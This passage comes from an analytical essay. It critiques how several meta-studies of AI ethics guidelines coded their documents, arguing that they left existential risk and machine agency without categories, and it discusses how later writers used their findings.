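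However, three of those four mentions are outside the parts that Jobin and colleagues list as their source text. For the AI4People report, for instance, they list only the action points. That leaves at least four documents with a relevant passage in the coded text, compared with six for solidarity. Others among the 84 may also touch on the subject.

A difference of two documents is a weak reason for leaving a subject out, and Jobin and colleagues report no minimum number of documents for creating a category. They also mention ideas from a single source, so they could have included a sentence on extinction. They mention "radical individualism" twice, both times apparently because of one statement by a European ethics group, and they cite one document for "a Certificate of Fairness".

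Machine agency was not especially rare, since at least nine documents address it, three more than address solidarity. Jobin and colleagues cite seven documents on whether AI itself can be accountable, and the other two are the Japanese society's rule and the European Parliament's report on "electronic persons." Including two editions of IEEE's guidelines would make eleven, if a recommendation against giving machines rights equal to human rights counts as a position on agency.

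IBM might be a twelfth. Jobin and colleagues list IBM's principles of January 2018 among their documents, but their reference for IBM leads to the 2017 page where IBM predicts that its systems will not realistically attain "independent agency". It is unclear which text their coder read.

So rarity cannot explain why machine agency has no category. Disagreement between the documents is a better explanation, because a row called "machine responsibility" would have counted Sage and UNI as though they agreed. It was reasonable for Jobin and colleagues to describe the dispute in prose, but their single sentence on it covers only seven of the nine or more documents.

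Floridi and Cowls were looking for principles that most of their six documents shared, and among the principles they took from those documents, only Asilomar's dealt with long-term risk at any length. This is a good reason for not giving the subject its own heading, but it does not explain why they kept the phrase "capability caution" and never mentioned existential risk.

### Other defences of the missing categories

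Anyone who summarises dozens of documents has to merge codes. Jobin and colleagues had 1,180 on ethical principles alone, too many for a useful table. Merging also blurs popular subjects such as transparency. Zeng and his colleagues point out that some people want transparency to check whether a decision was fair, and others want it to keep a system safe and under control. The Asilomar principles separate "Judicial Transparency" from "Failure Transparency", while most other documents choose one meaning or mix them.

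But a team can merge subjects and still let readers see what it merged. Jobin and colleagues list the codes they included under each principle. If they had added the two words "existential risk" to the codes under non-maleficence, readers would have known where to look. The Berkman Klein team could likewise have split its "long-term effects" into catastrophes and slower changes without adding a ninth theme.

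Another defence is that frequency does not measure importance. A subject that appears in three documents may matter more than one that appears in seventy, so a subject's absence from the table does not imply that it is unimportant. This is true, but it is a better defence for teams that only report what documents have in common than for teams that draw conclusions about importance from their counts. Hagendorff writes that accountability, privacy and fairness, his most frequent issues, "seem to provide the minimal requirements" for an ethically sound system. Jobin and colleagues infer an "emerging moral priority" from the many calls for transparency and justice.

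Jobin and colleagues rightly rely on their own judgement when they call for more attention to dignity, solidarity and sustainability, since counting can't determine what matters. But a researcher who takes this approach needs to decide which rare subjects deserve attention before choosing which to count.

The third defence is that most guidelines were about systems already in use. This fits a large part of the corpus, including the statement on AI in radiology and the advice for developers of chatbots. In the introduction to their preprint, Jobin and colleagues name job losses, malicious use, bias and a lack of accountability as the most prominent fears in recent research and the media. A coder who expects these subjects will probably recognise them more quickly.

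The defence doesn't fit OpenAI's Charter, which is about systems that nobody had built. The teams also coded other forecasts. Jobin and colleagues report that solidarity comes up mostly in relation to AI's effects on the labour market, many of which had yet to happen in 2019. Whether a machine can be held responsible is also a practical question when a delivery robot injures someone, even if the robot's abilities are limited.

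The team was aware of the debate. The preprint cites a 2014 chapter by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which deals with both superintelligence and the moral status of machines, as one of several studies of "ethical AI". It also cites a 2018 analysis for the European Parliament called *Should we fear artificial intelligence?*, but only in a remark about people's tendency to give more weight to bad things. The team probably regarded these works as background and did not expect the guidelines themselves to cover the same subjects.

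### Criticism of the method

Jobin and colleagues list limitations that mainly concern how they found and read the documents. Another team might find different documents, the search may have favoured English texts, new guidelines kept appearing, and coding always involves judgement. These points are fair, but none would have led a reader to suspect that a whole subject was missing. Schiff and colleagues object that a search for consensus can hide differences and omissions, and their objection fits the comparison of the six passages much better.

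The agreement the inventories found may also matter less than it seems to. The shared principles have some authority because they resemble those of medical ethics. But doctors share the aim of keeping patients healthy, and they have a long professional history, tested ways of putting principles into practice, and courts and licensing bodies that can punish them. AI developers have much less of this. Two companies could both promise to avoid harm and mean little by it, even if every guideline had warned about extinction.

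The division between near-term and long-term concerns also affected what the inventories could include. Academic writers on the ethics of AGI, both engineers and philosophers, generally treated existential risk as the central problem. Jobin and colleagues excluded academic articles, books, blog posts and anything issued by an individual author. That rule is sensible for a study of institutional guidelines, but it removed the most detailed discussions of superintelligence and left only short statements that institutions had been willing to adopt.

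"Near-term" and "long-term" are poor labels for this division because they combine several questions: how capable a system is, when it will exist, how certain its effects are and how bad they could be. A coding scheme that recorded capability and severity separately from timing would distinguish a fear of AGI within three years from a worry that ordinary software will slowly erode people's skills.

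### How later readers used the results

People outside the research teams mostly heard about consensus. In a 2020 interview with the Berkman Klein Center, Fjeld said a main takeaway was "such a convergence around general themes" among documents from companies, governments and advocacy groups. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that her team had wanted to distil the noise into generally agreed principles. It compared the result to a Venn diagram but admitted that this was an oversimplification.

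The comparison to a Venn diagram is useful because a full diagram would also show subjects outside the area where all the circles overlap, such as one that only Asilomar and Beijing raise. Such a subject is left out when a journalist or hurried researcher reports only the overlap.

Researchers also used the inventories as reference works. Jobin and colleagues cite Zeng's study among earlier "meta-assessments" of ethical AI, and Hagendorff cites three of the other inventories as comparisons of guidelines. Both therefore knew of a study with a category for AGI, but neither adopted the category. Later authors sometimes used the results carelessly. For example, a 2025 paper attributed the Berkman Klein Center's eight themes to Zeng's project.

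There is little evidence that later authors cited the inventories to show that guidelines ignored long-term risk or machine agency. Hagendorff makes the clearest such claim, about his own sample. Of the other four inventories, only Zeng's comments on how many guidelines covered AGI. Its finding that most did not would have been a sounder source for that claim.
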